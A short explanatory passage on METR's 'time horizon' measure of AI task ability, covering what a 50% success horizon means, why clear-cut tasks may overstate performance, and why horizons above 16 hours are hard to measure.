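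A model with a 12-hour horizon fails half of the 12-hour tasks, so the figure does not mean that it can replace a person for 12 hours. Like games, the tasks also have clear conditions for success, so the results may overstate how well models do at work with vaguer goals.

Chess ratings could keep rising after 2006 because programs could play one another. But to measure a time horizon, people must first do the tasks themselves, so a horizon of several weeks would require skilled people to spend weeks on each task. METR considers measurements of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.
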